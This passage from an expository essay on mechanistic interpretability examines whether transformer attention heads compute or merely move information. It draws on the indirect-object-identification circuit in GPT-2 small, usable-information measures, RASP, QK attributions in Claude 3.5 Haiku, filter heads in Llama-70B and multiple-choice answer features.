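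Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that method $f$ gives to the true value $y$ given input $x$, and $\varnothing$ means no input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, the result is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller set, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information, as decryption does. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that, for linear readers, a highly non-linear encoding may hold plenty of information but offer little that is usable.

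A linear reader is a natural choice for a language model because every later component, including the unembedding, reads the residual stream through a linear map (again leaving normalisation aside). If we still assume that the query contains only the position signal, a linear reader at the final "to" has no usable information about the name before the name mover acts. If the head attended equally to both names and copied both to that position, the reader would gain 5.64 bits. If the head selects the right name, the reader gains all 6.64 bits. Transport therefore accounts for most of the total, and selection adds the last bit, which distinguishes "Mary" from "John".

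If the reader has direct access to everything the name mover matches, namely the query and the vectors at the two names, transport no longer helps it. This reader has 5.64 usable bits before the head acts. Selection still adds the last bit, because no weighted sum can make the position signal determine which name counts. In this idealised case, selecting a token creates usable information in the same sense as decrypting a message.

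But if the query contains the repeated name itself, a weighted sum can find the answer by adding the two names in the opening clause and subtracting the repeated one, so the last bit was already usable before the head selected a token. GPT-2 small's queries contain both signals.

The amount of usable information also depends on which reader we choose. A reader with its own attention would not need the name mover to select a token. Xu and colleagues consider their measure stronger for making such assumptions explicit. Here the architecture limits the choice, because there is only one layer between name mover 10.0 and the unembedding.

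| Criterion | Name mover | Head that always copies the previous token |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the content it carries | No | No |
| Depends non-linearly on several inputs jointly | Yes | No |
| Follows a rule sensitive to differences in its inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Performs a step of the algorithm | Yes | Yes |
| Outputs information about the answer that no single input has | Yes, unless the query already identifies the name | No |
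| Makes the answer usable by later parts | Yes | Yes, but only by moving it |

To show that a name mover does more than transport, one therefore has to argue from joint dependence or from information. Saying that it follows a rule or performs a step is not enough, because the previous-token head does that too.

### Without the word "compute"

Because "compute" has so many meanings, two people could agree about everything a name mover does and still disagree about whether it computes. *Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers, 2011) discusses a similar example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the tree between them, and his friends argue over whether he goes round the squirrel. They agree on how the man and the squirrel moved and disagree only about what "going round" means.

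Chalmers proposes a test for whether a dispute like this is verbal. The two sides stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence they still disagree about that is part of the original dispute. If they can't find one, the dispute was probably verbal. He allows an exception for concepts so basic that no other words can express the disagreement, but that hardly applies to attention heads, which both sides can describe in terms of vectors, weights and logits.

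Without the words "compute", "process", "route" and "decide", Beckmann and Queloz would disagree with Kamath and colleagues about little. Both sides accept that attention scores depend on queries and keys together, and that heads can transform what they carry. Chalmers also suggests replacing a disputed word, here "compute", with numbered versions. Compute₁ could mean changing one name into another, and compute₂ could mean producing an output that depends jointly on a query and several keys. A name mover does compute₂ but not compute₁, and neither side has any reason to reject either claim.

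The choice of word can still have practical consequences. Anthropic's earlier diagrams of how a model reaches an answer treated attention patterns as fixed and left out why heads attended where they did. For the text about Aunt Sally, the diagram showed in effect that the model predicted "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". Kamath and colleagues write that this omission made the diagrams useless for many prompts. Researchers who think attention only moves information may see no reason to investigate why heads attend where they do.

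A factual disagreement also remains under the ban. One person may believe that the query already determines the answer when it reaches the name mover, and another may believe that it doesn't. To settle this, they would have to find out what the query contains, which could be a position to avoid, a name to avoid or the right name itself, and whether the keys contain only the candidates' names and positions or also a mark that singles out the correct one. They could then measure what the match adds by comparing how well one can predict the name from the query alone, from the candidates alone and from the head's output. If the query already identifies "Mary", the name mover only has to locate that name among the candidates. If the query holds a position and the keys hold two unmarked candidates, neither identifies "Mary" until the head matches them.

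## What does choosing the token add that copying does not?

If the query that reaches a name mover does not already identify the answer, the match between query and keys has to supply the missing information. For two candidates, a single formula gives the amount.

Let $D$ be the attention score of "Mary" minus that of "John", and suppose the head attends to nothing else. The softmax gives

$$A_{\text{Mary}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-D}}, \qquad A_{\text{John}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{D}},$$

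and subtracting one from the other leaves

$$A_{\text{Mary}} - A_{\text{John}} = \frac{e^{D/2}-e^{-D/2}}{e^{D/2}+e^{-D/2}} = \tanh(D/2).$$

If the OV circuit adds $c$ logits to a name per unit of attention, the head gives "Mary" a lead of $c\,\tanh(D/2)$. The hyperbolic tangent runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when $D$ is zero. So $c$ sets the largest lead the head can give either name, while $D$ sets which name leads and by what fraction of that maximum. With $c = 4$ and $D = 2$, the lead is 3.05, as in the earlier example. Doubling $c$ doubles the lead to 6.09, but doubling $D$ instead raises it only to 3.86, because the lead cannot exceed 4 when $c = 4$.

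*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses the same factorisation for heads in general. If a head's OV output were the same at every position, a measure of its contribution to the answer would reduce to a measure of its attention.

Real heads may copy some names better than others. Suppose full attention to "Mary" gives her a lead of $c_M$, and full attention to "John" gives him a lead of $c_J$. The lead for "Mary" is then

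$$\frac{c_M - c_J}{2} + \frac{c_M + c_J}{2}\,\tanh(D/2).$$

The first term is a bias from unequal copying. It can put "Mary" ahead without any selection, even when the head divides its attention evenly. But the bias is the same in every sentence about Mary and John, so the part of the lead that varies with the sentence comes from $D$. If each name is the right answer half the time, a head with only the first term is right half the time.

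$D$ equals $q \cdot (k_{\text{Mary}} - k_{\text{John}})$, so anything the two keys share adds equally to both scores and cancels out. A feature that marks both words as names can draw attention away from "store", but it doesn't affect which name gets more attention.

### A switch with a control bit

A multiplexer is a standard circuit component that does this job. It takes two data inputs and a control bit, and the bit determines which input it outputs. For a name mover, the data inputs are the names in the first and second positions, and the control bit indicates which position holds the repeated name. The head is a soft multiplexer because it outputs a blend of the two names, which is 99% one name and 1% the other when $D$ is about 4.6.

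To see what the switch adds, flip one coin for the order of the names and another for which position is repeated:

| First name | Second name | Repeated position | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | John | First | John |
| Mary | John | Second | Mary |
| John | Mary | First | Mary |
| John | Mary | Second | John |

Someone who knows only the order of the names, or only which one is repeated by position, can do no better than 50%. Together, the two facts determine the answer, which is "Mary" when exactly one of "Mary comes first" and "the first name is repeated" is true. This logical function is called exclusive-or.

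No weighted sum of the two facts can give the right answer in all four rows. Let $n = 1$ if Mary comes first and $-1$ if John does, and let $r = 1$ if the first position is repeated and $-1$ if the second is. Suppose a score $a + bn + gr$ is positive whenever the answer is "Mary" and negative whenever it is "John". The scores for the two "Mary" rows add up to $2a$, because the other terms cancel, and so do the scores for the two "John" rows. So $2a$ would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

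An attention head avoids the problem by multiplying the order of the names, which enters through the values, by the repeated position, which enters through the attention pattern. If $D_{12}$ is the score of the first name minus the score of the second, the head gives "Mary" a lead of $n\,c\,\tanh(D_{12}/2)$.

A single head can learn to find an answer that its query does not contain. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained individual heads, with no MLP layer, on an artificial task with sixteen candidates. Each candidate vector contained a label and two hidden codes. A "selector" vector contained the right candidate's codes but not its label, and the head had to output that label. The heads reached 99% accuracy in most versions of the task, and about 85% when a head with only eight dimensions had to match codes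 that varied continuously.

GPT-2 small is a less pure case because its S-inhibition heads also pass on the repeated name itself. If the only possible names are Mary and John, ruling out John leaves Mary whatever their order, so no exclusive-or is needed. But in the sum that Wang and colleagues fitted, about 70% of the usual logit difference depended on the position signal, and using that signal does require matching the names with their positions.

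### What freezing the pattern removes

A multiplexer with a fixed control bit acts as a wire, and an attention head with a frozen pattern is similarly reduced to a fixed linear map from the residual stream to its output. Elhage and colleagues found that a one-layer model is linear when its attention patterns are frozen. Again leaving normalisation aside, the same is true of attention-only models of any depth, because adding linear maps or applying them in sequence gives another linear map. The logits are then a weighted sum of contributions from the tokens.

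If we freeze the attention patterns of an idealised, attention-only IOI circuit on the usual Mary and John sentence, the name mover always attends to the first name. If we then replace "Mary" with "Anna", the head correctly copies "Anna". But if we instead change the giver from John to Mary, the head still copies "Mary", even though the right answer is now "John". The frozen circuit can adapt to a different token at the chosen position, but it can't choose a different position when the sentence requires one.

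### How one head affects another

The same contrast applies between heads. One head's output can feed into a later head's values, queries or keys, which Elhage and colleagues call V-composition, Q-composition and K-composition.

Suppose one head carries information from position $j$ to position $k$, and a later head reads that output as part of its values and carries it on to position $i$. With superscripts for the two heads, the information that travels this route is

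$$\sum_j \Big(\sum_k A^{(2)}_{ik}A^{(1)}_{kj}\Big)\, W^{(2)}_{OV}W^{(1)}_{OV}\,x_j .$$

The bracket is an attention pattern and the product of the two OV matrices is another OV matrix, so the pair has the same form as a single head that moves information directly from $j$ to $i$. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. They found that such heads did not play a significant role in small two-layer models.

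Q- and K-composition have no such reduction. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ are what the earlier head added at the query and key positions, and $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, the later head's score is

$$(x_i+u_i)^{\top} W_{QK}\,(x_j+u_j) = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,x_j + u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,x_j + x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,u_j + u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,u_j .$$

The second term is Q-composition, the third is K-composition, and the last needs both. In each, the earlier head's output multiplies something else, and the softmax then exponentiates the total. No single fixed attention pattern can reproduce the result, which is why Elhage and colleagues wrote that such effects are "not reducible" to movement.

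In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, earlier heads affect later ones through their values, queries and keys. The S-inhibition heads read the duplicate token heads' output through their values, so that step amounts to one longer movement of information. The name movers receive the S-inhibition heads' signal through their queries. The previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 affect the induction heads' keys. Cao and colleagues found weight components that connect these two heads to induction head 5.5. When they edited components of 4.11, its attention to the previous token fell at many positions.

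Elhage and colleagues thought this kind of composition made a large difference. They compared their one-layer models to look-up tables and their two-layer models to a computer program running an algorithm. The two-layer models had no MLP layers, so the difference came from heads acting on other heads.

### What selection can express in principle

RASP, a small programming language for describing what transformers can do, treats choosing a token as a separate operation. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), the paper that introduced RASP, defines two instructions for combining positions, "select" and "aggregate". Select compares every key with every query and records true or false for each pair. Aggregate averages the values at the positions marked true. To reverse "hey", a program selects for each position the one equally far from the other end, then aggregates the letters. Position 0 gets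 "y", position 1 gets "e" and position 2 gets "h".

*Tracr* (2023), which compiles RASP programs into transformer weights, describes select and aggregate together as roughly one attention head, and RASP's single-position operations as roughly an MLP layer. It introduces select and aggregate as the means of moving information between positions. But select can apply any true-or-false test to two inputs, so moving information this way includes a comparison.

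If every position could see the whole sentence, the IOI rule would be short: count how often each name occurs, then select the one that occurs once. But GPT-2 cannot look ahead. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), which defines RASP-L, a restricted version of the RASP language, notes that most earlier work on RASP assumed models that can look ahead, and that removing this ability significantly changes how one writes programs. For IOI, a program without it could find the earlier copy of the name from the second "John", carry that copy's position to "to", and there select the name at a different position. Wang and colleagues found something close to this in GPT-2 small.

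A RASP program shows that a transformer could represent a procedure, but not that training would find it. RASP is also less restricted than a real head. It allows any test on a query and a key, whereas a head can only take the dot product of two short vectors. Earlier layers must therefore encode the relevant properties so that the dot product is high when the test is true. A RASP selector can also select no position, whereas softmax weights always sum to one. In an example in *Tracr*, a row that selects no position returns zero.

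Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, go further and prove that heads can replace MLP layers altogether. Their construction uses the two-candidate softmax again. They add a constant "bias token" to the text and let each position attend only to itself and to that token. Let $x$ be the input to an MLP neuron. The head gives the current position a score of 0 and the bias token a score of $-x$, so the weight on the current position is

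$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The head reads the value $x$ from the current position and 0 from the bias token, and outputs $x\,\sigma(x)$. This is SiLU, a common activation function for MLP neurons. An input of 3 gives 2.86, and an input of −3 gives −0.14. The head passes on large positive inputs almost unchanged and reduces large negative inputs to almost zero by dividing its attention between the current position and the bias token.

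The proof is exact for SiLU and approximate for two other common activation functions, ReLU and GeLU. It needs one attention head per MLP neuron, so replacing the MLP in one layer of GPT-3 would add 49,152 heads to the existing 96. It also relies on an unusual restriction on where each position may attend. Huben and Morris show how to build this restriction into the weights, but for GPT-2 this requires a constant of over a billion and would interfere with training. It is unknown whether such a model could compete with an ordinary one.

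The construction is therefore weak evidence about how trained heads work, and its heads hardly move anything between positions. But it rules out one argument that attention only moves information, which is that only MLP layers have the right kind of non-linearity to compute. A softmax over two positions can do the same computation as an MLP neuron applying SiLU, so anyone who thinks the neuron computes should accept that attention can too.

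### What selection cannot do

Choosing a source gives a head control over how much it takes from each place. It gives no control over what the head takes from a given place, and this is the cause of the "keep … in bay" error described earlier. Elhage and colleagues write the effect of one head on a source token $a$, a current token $b$ and an output token $c$ as a product,

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c),$$

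where the QK circuit supplies the first factor and the OV circuit the second. Fix the source as "keep" and consider the four combinations of "in" or "at" with "mind" or "bay". Because each effect is a product, multiplying the effects for "in mind" and "at bay" gives the same number as multiplying those for "in bay" and "at mind". If a head helps with both correct phrases, it must help with both wrong ones too.

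A name mover doesn't have this problem because it has two sources with different contents. Selection adds something only when there are alternatives. With one source, a model can still get the right result by using two heads, one that attends from "in" and promotes "mind" and another that attends from "at" and promotes "bay".

Larger models may routinely do something like this. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. Each unit in the replacement read one feature and moved it using a mixture of several heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each unit to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same accuracy. They also found signs that where information moves is linked to what information moves, although the two are separate in any one head.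 They describe all these results as preliminary.

### The case of Aunt Sally

Freezing attention patterns is useful because it lets us add contributions together. Kamath and colleagues explain that Anthropic's earlier diagrams, called attribution graphs, relied on freezing to keep the connections between features linear.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traced this answer to the earlier "Sally". That is correct, but tracing a word to its earlier occurrence would be just as correct for any copied word. In the formula for two candidates, the graph includes $c$ and the attention weight but omits $D$.

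Kamath and colleagues filled the gap in two steps. They first worked out which heads carry each connection. For a source feature with activation $a_s$ and direction $v_s$, and a target feature with activation $a_t$ and direction $v_t$, the share that passes through head $h$ is

$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^{\top}\,W_{OV}^{h}\,v_s\big)\,A^{h}_{ts}.$$

They call this the head loading. To calculate it, they extracted features at every layer so that each connection crossed only one attention layer, because the number of routes through different heads grows exponentially with the number of layers crossed.

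They then explained the scores of those heads. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features, approximates the residual stream at position $i$ as $\sum_a f_a(i)\,v_a$, where $f_a(i)$ is the activation of feature $a$. Putting this into the attention score gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} f_a(i)\,f_b(j)\;v_a^{\top} W_{QK}\,v_b \;+\; \text{terms with the bias or the error}.$$

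Each term in the attention score pairs a feature on the query side with a feature on the key side. Researchers can list these pairs in order of size, which is called a QK attribution.

At the second "Aunt", the heads combine two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues tested this by steering, which means scaling a feature up or down while the model runs. They scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads use them to form attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

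The values at "Sally" were unaffected, so these heads could have copied the name as well as before, but the steering removed what had made them attend to it. The experiment did require steering about 3–10% of the model's heads. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of the other heads, steering fewer than half as many was enough, so they suspect that later heads compensate when one head stops attending.

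In a version of the prompt about Aunt Mary Sue, the model has to continue "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Features for "Mary" in the query match features for "token after 'Mary'" in the key. Features for the name of an aunt or uncle also match between the query and the key. The two matches add in the score, which the softmax exponentiates, so they multiply in the weights. A word that meets both conditions therefore gets much more weight than a word that meets only one. If each match added 2 to the score, one match would favour "Sue" over an unmatched word by about 7 to 1, and both together by about 55 to 1.

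Jermyn and colleagues make a similar point about multiple-choice questions, where they think "all of the interesting logic" is in which answer the model attends to. Many researchers still leave this selection out of their analysis because it is hard to include. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies attribution graphs to the image generator FLUX.1, treats attention weights as constants, so its graphs show where information flows but not why the model attends where it does. The paper leaves that problem to future work.

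### Choosing an operation

So far, the selected token has reached the output unchanged, but in another example from Kamath and colleagues, the heads change what they carry. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand" ("big"). The original attribution graph showed features for "small" leading to features for "large". Anthropic's researchers had guessed that "opposite heads" reverse the meaning, but could not confirm this or explain why such heads would act in this sentence.

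Kamath and colleagues used QK attributions to find a limited set of heads that carry the connection from "small" to "large". "Opposite" features in the query and "adjective" features in the key both contribute to these heads' attention scores. Scaling down the "opposite" features made "large" much less likely, and the model began to predict words close to "small", such as "peu" and "faible". With stronger steering, it predicted "petit" itself. Scaling down the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

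In these heads, the OV circuit turns a word into its opposite and the QK circuit controls whether this happens, so selecting a word also applies an operation to it. Because softmax attention weights always sum to one, the head presumably attends to other positions when the prompt doesn't call for an opposite.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) examined the English version in GPT-2 after training the model further to use as few attention connections as possible. They gave each pair of positions a gate that can close completely, which lets a head attend to nothing. The retrained model kept 0.22% of its connections, while its prediction loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the connection from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original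 model.

Draye and colleagues regard their result as agreeing with that of Kamath and colleagues, and both found features for "opposite" acting on attention. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, these features act through the query, but in the retrained GPT-2 they act mainly through the key at "large", while features for words in brackets or quotation marks drive the query. The models differ in size and training, so both accounts may be right. Evidently, models can divide the work between query and key in more than one way.

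Draye and colleagues also trained a small, sparsely connected model to add two-digit numbers. It first attends to the digits it adds, and in the next layer it attends to the carry only when there is one. Freezing the attention pattern from a sum without a carry would give wrong answers for sums with one.

### Explaining a choice by its alternatives

A QK attribution explains a score, but how much a head attends to a word depends on how that score compares with the others, as Kamath and colleagues acknowledge. Their method lists the contributions at every position, including negative ones, but researchers still have to check them by hand to find out why a head did not attend to something else.

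Suppose that, in the IOI sentence, a feature for names in general adds 5 to the scores of both "Mary" and "John", and a feature for position adds 2 to "Mary" alone. An attribution of the score at "Mary" ranks the name feature first, even though that feature raises both scores equally and only the position feature affects the choice between the names.

The size of a contribution to a score can also mislead, because its effect depends on the current attention weight $A$. A small increase in a word's score changes $A$ by about $A(1-A)$ times that increase. This factor is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 but about 0.01 at 0.99, so the same contribution has roughly 25 times less effect. The score gap a word needs also depends on how many other words there are. To get a weight of 0.99, its score must be 4.6 higher than that of a single other word, or 11.5 higher than those of 999 others with equal scores.

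Some newer methods take the softmax into account. Franco and colleagues found that ranking contributions by their effect on the attention weight rather than the score helped make their circuits much less noisy than in the method's earlier version. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* instead looks for the comparison in the model's weights. In a four-layer model, it found components of the attention matrices that typically span several heads and interact in pairs. For example, a query component that is active on some forms of "to be" pairs with a key component to detect "it" followed by such a verb.

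The method that Lee and colleagues developed builds the alternatives in from the start. For each query $q$, they take one key $k^+$ that matches it in some property and another, $k^-$, that does not, and they keep other properties the same where they can. Averaging over many examples gives the matrix

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{+\top}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{-\top}\big].$$

The matrix's diagonal sums to the average of $q\cdot k^+ - q\cdot k^-$, which is the score gap $D$ between a matching and a non-matching candidate (before the usual scaling). A singular value decomposition of the matrix shows which directions in the query and the key produce that gap.

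In their artificial task, Lee and colleagues swapped two keys' components in these directions, and all of the attention moved from one candidate to the other. They then studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that pick out the items in a requested category from a list, such as the fruits in a list that also contains animals and vehicles. For each of five categories, the match depended on a single direction. Swapping the keys' components in all five directions together moved much more attention than swapping their components in five random directions.

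It did not move all of it, though, so the heads must also match on something other than category. The method cannot identify the other property, because a researcher has to choose which property to compare before running the method.

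## Does the head test the condition itself or read a verdict reached earlier?

How much an attention head has to work out when it matches a query to a key depends on what earlier layers have written into the two vectors. If they have already marked one candidate as the right answer, the head only has to find the mark. If the query holds a condition such as "is a fruit" and the keys describe the candidates, the head still has to determine which candidate meets the condition. Other heads compare two words in a statement, and the model's reply depends on whether the words fit together. Researchers have found heads of all three kinds, and those with the least left to do are used to answer multiple-choice questions.

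### A mark on the right option

When asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". As in the Aunt Sally example, Anthropic's original attribution graph traced the answer only as far as the earlier "B" in the prompt. Kamath and colleagues used QK attributions to find out why the heads attended to that option. On the key side, the tokens of option B carried a "correct answer" feature. On the query side, part of the match came from a term that is the same for every text, and part from features that are active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question.

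In that match, the keys already contain whatever distinguishes 1945 from 1776. The query contains nothing about the war, so the same query would work for a question about chemistry. Because of the constant term, these heads also tend to attend to correct answers all the time, and more strongly when the text requires one.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues steered the "correct answer" features on the key side. They first weakened these features at option B, then also added them at option A or C. The model's answer changed with the steering, which they took as confirming the mechanism.

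They could not explain how option B came to be marked as correct. The graph suggested that the "correct answer" features came from two sources: features at "1945" for the year the war ended, and features at the question for the end of the war. Beyond that, the graph traced inputs from other positions only to error nodes, which represent whatever the sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct. So this head reads a verdict, but an earlier attention head may have produced that verdict by matching the option with the question.

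Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found similar marks in two open models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from an activation, on school science questions with four options. At the line break after each option, a probe could predict whether the model would choose that option. On a different task, where the model only had to repeat a colour named in the question, the same probe separated right options from wrong ones perfectly in the middle and later layers.

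To find out whether the models use this information, Wong and colleagues swapped the labels of the right option and a wrong one. They then edited the activations after both options along the probe's single direction, giving each label the value it had before the swap. This undid 87% of the swap's effect on the original label's logit in Llama and 45% in Qwen. So the answer depends at least partly on the marks on the options.

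Wong and colleagues also found a signal that the model apparently does not use in the same way. Right after the last option, well before "Answer:", a probe could read the position of the winning option, but patching this signal there had a negligible effect on the answer. Patching the probe's directions had a large effect only at the last token, the bracket before the letter. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from the difference between their two patching experiments, since one changed a single direction and the other changed several.

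If the head relies on marks on the individual options, it may still compute something. Two plausible answers may both be marked, one more strongly than the other. The softmax then compares the marks and gives most of the attention to the option with the strongest one. Comparing marks is a small step next to working out when the war ended, but no single mark contains the result.

### One head, many kinds of mark

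In *HeadVis* (2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues studied one of the answer-selecting heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku across ordinary text. None of the examples the head responded to most strongly was a multiple-choice question. In one, the head helped with a function that classifies the sentiment of a text, and in another, with a dialogue between two speakers.

In every example examined, the OV circuit copied content stored at the token the head attended to. The QK circuit matched key features for content that the model had marked as relevant with query features for being about to produce such content, but the features differed from case to case. For example, the query feature for multiple choice was never active together with the key feature for sentiment.

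Luger and colleagues then passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and checked which other features the matrix mapped close to it. They found other features that mark content as relevant, including some that had nothing to do with multiple choice. These features are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, meaning their dot products are close to zero. But the key matrix maps them to similar keys, so a query that matches one tends to match the others. The query matrix likewise maps different features to similar queries.

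The head's own weights make it treat many unrelated marks as equivalent, so it does a little more than detect one particular mark. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single general function, helping the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention. But they examined only a handful of examples and say they are not fully convinced. They also lack a description of the head precise enough to test on every example.

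### A condition in the query

A model can't mark the right option while reading a list if the question comes afterward. Suppose a prompt lists "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and then asks for the fruit. The model computes the key at "Peach" before it reads the word "fruit", so the key can indicate that a peach is a fruit, but not that "Peach" is the answer.

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied this task in Llama-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. They found heads in its middle layers that attend from the end of the prompt to the items that meet the stated condition. They call these filter heads, after "filter", the programming function that returns the items in a list that satisfy a condition.

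The keys could not contain a verdict, but the query might. By the end of the prompt, some earlier head could already have fetched "Peach", and the filter head would then only have to find the word again. To check what the query contains, Sen Sharma and colleagues moved it from one prompt to another:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as one that asks for the fruit in a list, and save the filter heads' queries at the end.
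2. Take a destination prompt that asks for something else, such as the vehicle, in a list with no items in common with the first. This list also contains a fruit.
3. Run the destination prompt with the saved queries in place of the heads' own, and leave the keys and values as they are.
4. Check which item in the destination list the model now considers most likely.

If the query holds the condition "is a fruit", the model should now name the fruit in the second list, even though the correct answer to the second prompt is a vehicle. The causality score is the share of prompt pairs in which this happens. Sen Sharma and colleagues used 1,024 examples about object categories to choose the set of 79 heads, fewer than 2% of those in the model. They then tested the set on other examples that the model answered correctly without patching.

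| Condition | Causality score |
|---|---|
| Category of object | 0.863 |
| Person's profession | 0.836 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 |
| Person's nationality | 0.504 |
| Rhymes with a given word | 0.041 |

The heads chosen for finding fruit and vehicles work almost as well for finding actors, so they are not specific to one kind of category. They have almost no effect on finding rhymes. The model had answered the rhyming questions in the test correctly, so it must find rhymes mostly in some other way.

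The lower scores for nationalities and landmarks seem to come partly from the keys. When Sen Sharma and colleagues put "Recall the nationality of these people:" before the list, the score rose from 0.504 to 0.625, and a similar instruction for landmarks raised the score from 0.576 to 0.670. The instruction presumably leads the model to write more of the relevant facts at each name, where the heads can match them.

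Sen Sharma and colleagues also used source prompts that asked for a fruit when the list contained none, and the causality score was still 0.80. The head's choice therefore doesn't depend mainly on the query containing a particular fruit, say "Plum". Such a query might select the apple in the second list without any general condition, because a plum resembles an apple more than it resembles a watch.

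Some of the queries did carry the position of the source prompt's answer. When patching failed, the model sometimes chose the item in that position. Averaging the queries over versions of the source prompt with the answer in different positions reduced this effect and raised the scores by 7 to 10 points. The scores in the table include this correction.

The heads' selection depends on both the keys and the query. In another experiment, Sen Sharma and colleagues inserted the fruit query and also swapped the fruit's keys with those of an unrelated item in the same list. The model then named the unrelated item in 78.3% of cases. The swap moved only the keys, so the heads had selected an item by its key and then passed on whatever was at that position.

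Adding two queries together gives further evidence that they work as conditions. If $q_1$ is a query for fruit and $q_2$ one for vehicles, the score for a key $k$ is

$$(q_1+q_2)\cdot k = q_1\cdot k + q_2\cdot k,$$

so an item that matches either query should get a higher score than one that matches neither. When they inserted the sum, the model chose the item that was a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of cases.

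The model also needs these heads for the task. When Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked them from attending to anything except a token at the start of the prompt, accuracy at picking the right item fell from 100% to 22.5%. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads left accuracy at 99.6%. But the model can evidently answer some other questions about a list without these heads. For counting the items in a category, blocking the heads found for that task only reduced accuracy to 89.8%. For checking whether the list contained such an item, accuracy stayed at 98.6%.

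For the selection tasks, the evidence fits the idealised case in which neither the query alone nor the candidates alone identify the answer. The query holds a condition that applies to any list, and the keys describe items without reference to the question. The model determines which item meets the condition only when the heads match the query against the keys.

### When the question comes first

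Llama-70B is 99.3% accurate whether the question comes before or after the list. But when the question comes first, moving the filter heads' queries from one prompt to another has almost no effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that in this order the model evaluates each item as it reads it. If the question asks for a fruit, the model can store a flag on "Peach" marking it as a match, and then only has to find that flag at the end of the prompt.

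They tested this by removing the flags. They replaced each item's activations in the list with activations from a neutral text that contained the same word but no question. Accuracy fell to 46.1% when the question came first but stayed at 96.1% when it came last. Replacing the activations also removes other information, such as what came earlier in the list, but the 96.1% result suggests that losing it does little harm.

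They then put a flag on the wrong item. Suppose the list contains a peach, a scooter and a pen, and the prompt asks for the fruit. They took the activations at "Pen" from a run that asked for something to write with, and those at every other item from a run whose question that item did not satisfy. Only "Pen" should then carry a flag. At one layer, they also replaced the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a prompt that asked for another item, such as the vehicle. When that layer was early, the model chose the pen, which satisfied neither question. When the question came after the list, adding the flag made almost no difference.

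A model can use both methods at once. When Sen Sharma and colleagues took queries from prompts with the question first and inserted them into prompts with the question last, the causality score was 0.398. So the filter heads' queries still contain some of the condition even when the model relies mainly on flags.

The order of the prompt therefore changes where the model tests the condition. The filter heads test it when the question comes last, but when the question comes first, the model tests it at each item, before the final heads act. Some head must then bring the condition from the question to the item, and it is unclear whether the comparison that follows happens in another head's match or in an MLP layer.

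The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that marks are not the main mechanism for multiple choice. It compares prompts that put the question first with prompts that put the options first, using three combinations of Llama 3 model and question type for which accuracy was at least 90% either way. The heads that contributed most directly to the right answer were nearly the same in both orders. When the options come first, no option can carry a mark for being correct, so the post concludes that the models must mainly use something else in both cases.

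The post's evidence shows that the same heads produce the answer, but not that they respond to the same information. A head could match a "correct answer" mark when there is one and a description of the option when there isn't. The head that Luger and colleagues studied, in a different model, can respond to many different marks with one set of weights. The post acknowledges that circuits with and without the mark might use the same heads. Its argument does show that marks cannot be the whole explanation, because for a question such as which hand would win at rock-paper-scissors, the model cannot judge the first option until it has read the second.

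### Do these two things go together?

Some heads use the match itself to check whether a statement is true. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found two groups of heads, which they call concordance heads and discordance heads, that attend from the stated color back to "banana". They had expected the model to recall the color of a banana first and then compare it with the stated color, but they found no clear evidence of this.

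| | Stated color is yellow | Stated color is red |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance heads | Match raises attention to "banana" | Match lowers it |
| Discordance heads | Match lowers attention to "banana" | Match raises it |

These heads attend to "banana", which is not the answer to either question, and their OV circuits transform the features there rather than copy an answer. A concordance head turns features of the noun into a feature for "plausible properties of things", which leads to "Yes". A discordance head produces a feature for "discordant statements", which leads to "No".

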